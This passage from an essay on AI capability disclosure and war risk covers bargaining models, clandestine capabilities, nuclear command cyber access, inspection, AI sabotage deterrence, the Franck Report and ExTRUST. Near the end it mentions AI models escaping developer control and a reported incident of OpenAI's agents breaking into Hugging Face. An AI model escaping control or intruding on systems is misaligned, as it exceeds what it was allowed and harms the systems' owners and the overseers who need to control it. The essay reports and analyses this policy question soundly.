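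A government that announces a large lead before the lead has made it stronger may therefore provoke an attack. Staying silent is also risky, because B may suspect the lead anyway. In the example, if B thinks there is more than a 60% chance that A's strength is about to jump, it attacks even when A offers the whole of this year's prize. This holds even if A has no secret project, because A can't prove it has none.

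A can also make itself less threatening by sharing the capability or a defence against it. If its chance of winning a war next year then rises only to 0.5, it can keep the peace by giving B 0.9 of this year's prize. A then gets 0.7 over the two years, compared with the 0.5 it could expect from war. Fearon found the same incentive in his model, and points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too.

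Coordinated disclosure works like compensation when both sides run the same software, because a patch for a common operating system also protects the rival. It does not protect software that only the rival uses, and the flaws most useful to a state's military are likely to be in that software.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war, meaning an attack on a rival that is about to pull ahead, and attributes this risk mainly to the commitment problem. The risk depends on how long a lead lasts. Several developers matched Anthropic's Mythos within five months, and a lead that short gives a rival little reason to fight. The danger would be much greater if a state's AI began improving itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

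### Which secrets states reveal

Some military capabilities, such as a new tank, still work after an enemy has seen them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied *clandestine capabilities*, which may stop working once an adversary understands them. A state's decision to reveal one depends largely on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond.

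| American capability | Other ways to do it? | Could the Soviet Union respond easily? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking missile submarines, 1960s | Few | Yes | Kept it secret |
| CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command, early 1980s | Few | Yes | Kept it secret |
| Listening to air defence radio, 1983 | Several | No, changing the system was slow and expensive | Revealed it after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner |
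| Tracking missile submarines, 1980s | Few | No, building quieter submarines was hard | Discussed it publicly |

The first and last rows both concern tracking Soviet submarines. A spy ring in the US Navy revealed the early tracking to the Soviet Union, which built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the capability and was confident that the Soviet Union couldn't easily respond. Austin Long said in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, that American officials then wanted Soviet leaders to see the US advantage as a mountain too high to climb.

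By this test, revealing a flaw in a rival's missile software is a poor choice, because the rival can repair it quickly. Revealing a model that finds flaws is a better choice, because the rival doesn't learn which flaws to repair, so the model's owner keeps most of its military advantage. The rival may still search its own code harder and start building a similar model.

Long thinks that revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, because in a crisis the rival can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for it in crises. They say a state might reveal a secret instead of taking military action, to reduce the risk in a confrontation that neither side wants to abandon, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The two views are compatible if a state in immediate danger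 cares less about what its rival could fix within two years.

A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long's earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), describes how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of an effective Soviet defence.

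Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same division, and adds that forces may perform badly with a secret weapon they have never practised using. Secrecy can also confuse a government's own planning. In some classified war games, participants have to trust that a secret capability exists and works, which one American war-gamer called "magic pixie dust". If a government can't plan around its own AI capability, it has no way to tell how a rival would react to it.

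### Secret access to nuclear command

The hidden-strength problem is most dangerous when the secret concerns nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to know that the other can retaliate, while a cyber operation usually works only if its target doesn't know about it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that cyberattacks on a nuclear state's weapons or the systems that command them can undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

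Suppose A has secretly found a way to block B's launch orders. In a crisis both stand firm, B because it believes its missiles will work and A because it believes they won't. If A demonstrated its access, B would become more cautious, but B would also fix the flaw, so A has a reason to stay quiet. A may also be wrong that it can still block the orders, because B may have replaced the faulty software since A last checked, perhaps without knowing about the flaw. As AI helps states repair more of their code, such accidental repairs should become more common.

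Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that gaining remote control of nuclear systems is hard in practice. He also warns that an intrusion could cause confusion and breakdown inside the target's organisation, which might matter more in a crisis than any warhead the attacker disabled. A spy who only wants to read messages could cause the same alarm, since the victim can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

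A surprise attack can also be tempting in its own right. Let A's chance of winning be p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it waits for B to strike. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is safe from both sides' temptation to attack when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

With costs of 0.1 each, a difference of more than 0.2 is enough. He doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. A new AI capability would have no such record of peace, and its owner would know the advantage might disappear with the next patch.

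### What inspectors would see

Arms control could solve both of Fearon's problems if inspectors could confirm what each side has, but states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security.

The rising-strength example shows how this can stop an innocent state from proving its innocence. A has no secret project, but B is suspicious enough to attack, and a war now is worth 0.5 to A. If inspectors could reassure B without learning anything else, A would get 0.7. But inspectors who search A's laboratories will probably also learn where its networks are weak, which lowers A's chance of winning any later war. If that chance falls from 0.3 to less than 0.2, A gets less than 0.5 by accepting the inspection, so it does better to refuse and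 fight.

An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. To confirm that a data centre isn't training a banned model, inspectors may need access that would also help a saboteur. The article adds that some Cold War agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint.

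Inspection methods that reveal fewer secrets would make more agreements possible. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and electricity use without entering it. But these estimates provide little information about what a model can do, and the most worrying AI capabilities may not need an unusually large data centre.

A change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book.

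### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on trust. They argued that any state trying to gain unilateral dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying, move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The three men thought this already described relations between the superpowers. To make it more stable, they wanted states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and make their projects more visible to each other.

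Sabotage serves the same purpose as B's attack in the rising-strength example, with smaller losses. If it keeps A's chance of winning at 0.3 instead of letting it rise to 0.8, B's share next year goes from 0.1 to 0.6. An operation that works half of the time is worth 0.25 to B if A doesn't retaliate. A six-month delay like Iran's after Stuxnet would erase most of a seven-month AI lead. Stuxnet is an encouraging precedent because it did not start a war, but Iran had far less power to retaliate than China or the United States has.

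Sceptics of AI deterrence think the nuclear comparison fails. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence held because neither side could win. If the first state to build artificial general intelligence could win outright, rival states would each have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other did. By this argument, a threat of sabotage could make an early launch more likely, because a state that expects an attack on its project next month has a reason to deploy its system this month.

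A threat also works only against projects that rivals can see. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, expect states to hide any AI breakthrough that gives them a strategic advantage. They describe AI systems generating and testing a thousand possible codebreaking methods for a few hundred dollars. Satellites could not detect a project that small. They also worry that deterrence will fail if victims can't tell who attacked them, a common problem with covert sabotage.

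The plan's need for openness is hard to meet for the same reason. A state that expects sabotage will hide its data centres, and rivals who can't find them will assume the worst. Under this form of deterrence, saboteurs also learn where to look from a public warning that a laboratory has found a dangerous capability. The laboratory can reduce that danger by describing the capability and its planned response, but not the computers involved. Rivals also have less reason to attack if the laboratory has already shared a defence against the capability.

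### The Franck Report

In 1945 American scientists faced a choice between a surprise atomic attack, a demonstration of the bomb and secrecy. On 11 June, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago sent the government a report on how to use the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, chaired the group. It included Leo Szilard, who had tried before the war to keep the chain reaction secret.

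The Franck Report argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists wrote that the United States could not keep its monopoly because other countries knew the basic physics and might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. They warned that surprise use would shock the world and make it harder to persuade other countries to accept international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

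They also gave the argument for silence. If the government thought an international agreement was unlikely, they wrote, even an early demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner. Their advice therefore depended on how likely an agreement was, and they urged the government to judge that before acting.

Five days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, told the government that they could not think of a technical demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

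President Truman had given Stalin a vague warning at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, mentioning only a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the hint gave nothing away. Truman also gained nothing from it, since he made no proposal for controlling the weapon. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

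The scientists were right about how long the monopoly would last, but nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement. The Soviet programme was already under way, so the American secret protected less than its holders believed. Demonstrating the bomb would not have weakened it, whereas a state that shows off a secret way into its rival's computers may lose that access. The case for demonstration is therefore weaker for software flaws than it was for the bomb. It is stronger for a model that can keep finding new flaws.

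### Comparing stockpiles in secret

States could remove some dangerous secrets without revealing any others. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRUST*, designed a system that lets governments identify which software flaws they hold in common. It uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data.

1. Each state describes a flaw in a standard form that gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the faulty function.
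2. It enters the description into the system in encrypted form, and can't change or withdraw it afterwards.
3. Any state can check for matches at any time, without asking the others for permission.
4. If two states have entered the same flaw, the system reports the match, and they can consider telling the software's maker.

The designers assume that every other participant may be cheating. They rejected a simpler design based on secure computer chips because states would have to trust the country that made the chips. The system has no central operator. The designers expected about five states to take part at first.

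Two states' incentives change when they hold the same flaw. In the stockpiling game of Moore and colleagues, both then gain if either reports it. States normally can't see when they hold the same flaw, but ExTRUST would let them find out.

The weakest part of the system is how states describe the flaws. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that two states may describe the same flaw differently and miss a match, or describe two different flaws identically and get a false one. A strong AI model would also make the system easier to misuse. A state could use one to find thousands of flaws, enter them all, and learn which ones its rivals hold. It could then quietly protect itself against those and keep the others. When a flaw has no match, its holder learns that no other participant has entered it and may feel safer keeping it, even though a rival may have left its best flaws out.

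ExTRUST compares flaws, so it can't show whether a rival has a model that finds them. To check for that, two governments could let a neutral evaluator test their models and tell each government whether the other's models were above an agreed level of ability, without publishing a score. Each government would have to trust the evaluator with its secrets, and Coe and Vaynman's objection would still apply to anything else the evaluator saw.

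### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an international agreement on AI risks. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
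- developers tell governments and the public what they know about the dangers, and report incidents promptly
- outside experts can check whether developers are handling those dangers properly
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The second guardrail, on disclosure, covers developers. The announcement sets no duty for one state to warn another, and it doesn't mention capabilities that governments develop or hold. It also doesn't specify which governments a developer should tell. If an American laboratory tells only Washington and a Chinese one tells only Beijing, each government will know more about its own country's AI but no more about its rival's. This would increase the private information that makes bargaining fail.

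The details may change because Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards it wants other countries to discuss. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other governments, which could give them a shared way to test models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs support from the United States and China.

A duty to warn other states would be easiest to begin with accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, without having to describe their weapons. A similar agreement for AI could require a state to warn others if a model escapes its developer's control or attacks foreign computers without orders. The warning would reveal little about the state's military strength, and it would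 stop a rival from mistaking the accident for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. If the victim had been a Chinese government laboratory, the five-day wait for an explanation might have led China to believe the break-in was deliberate.
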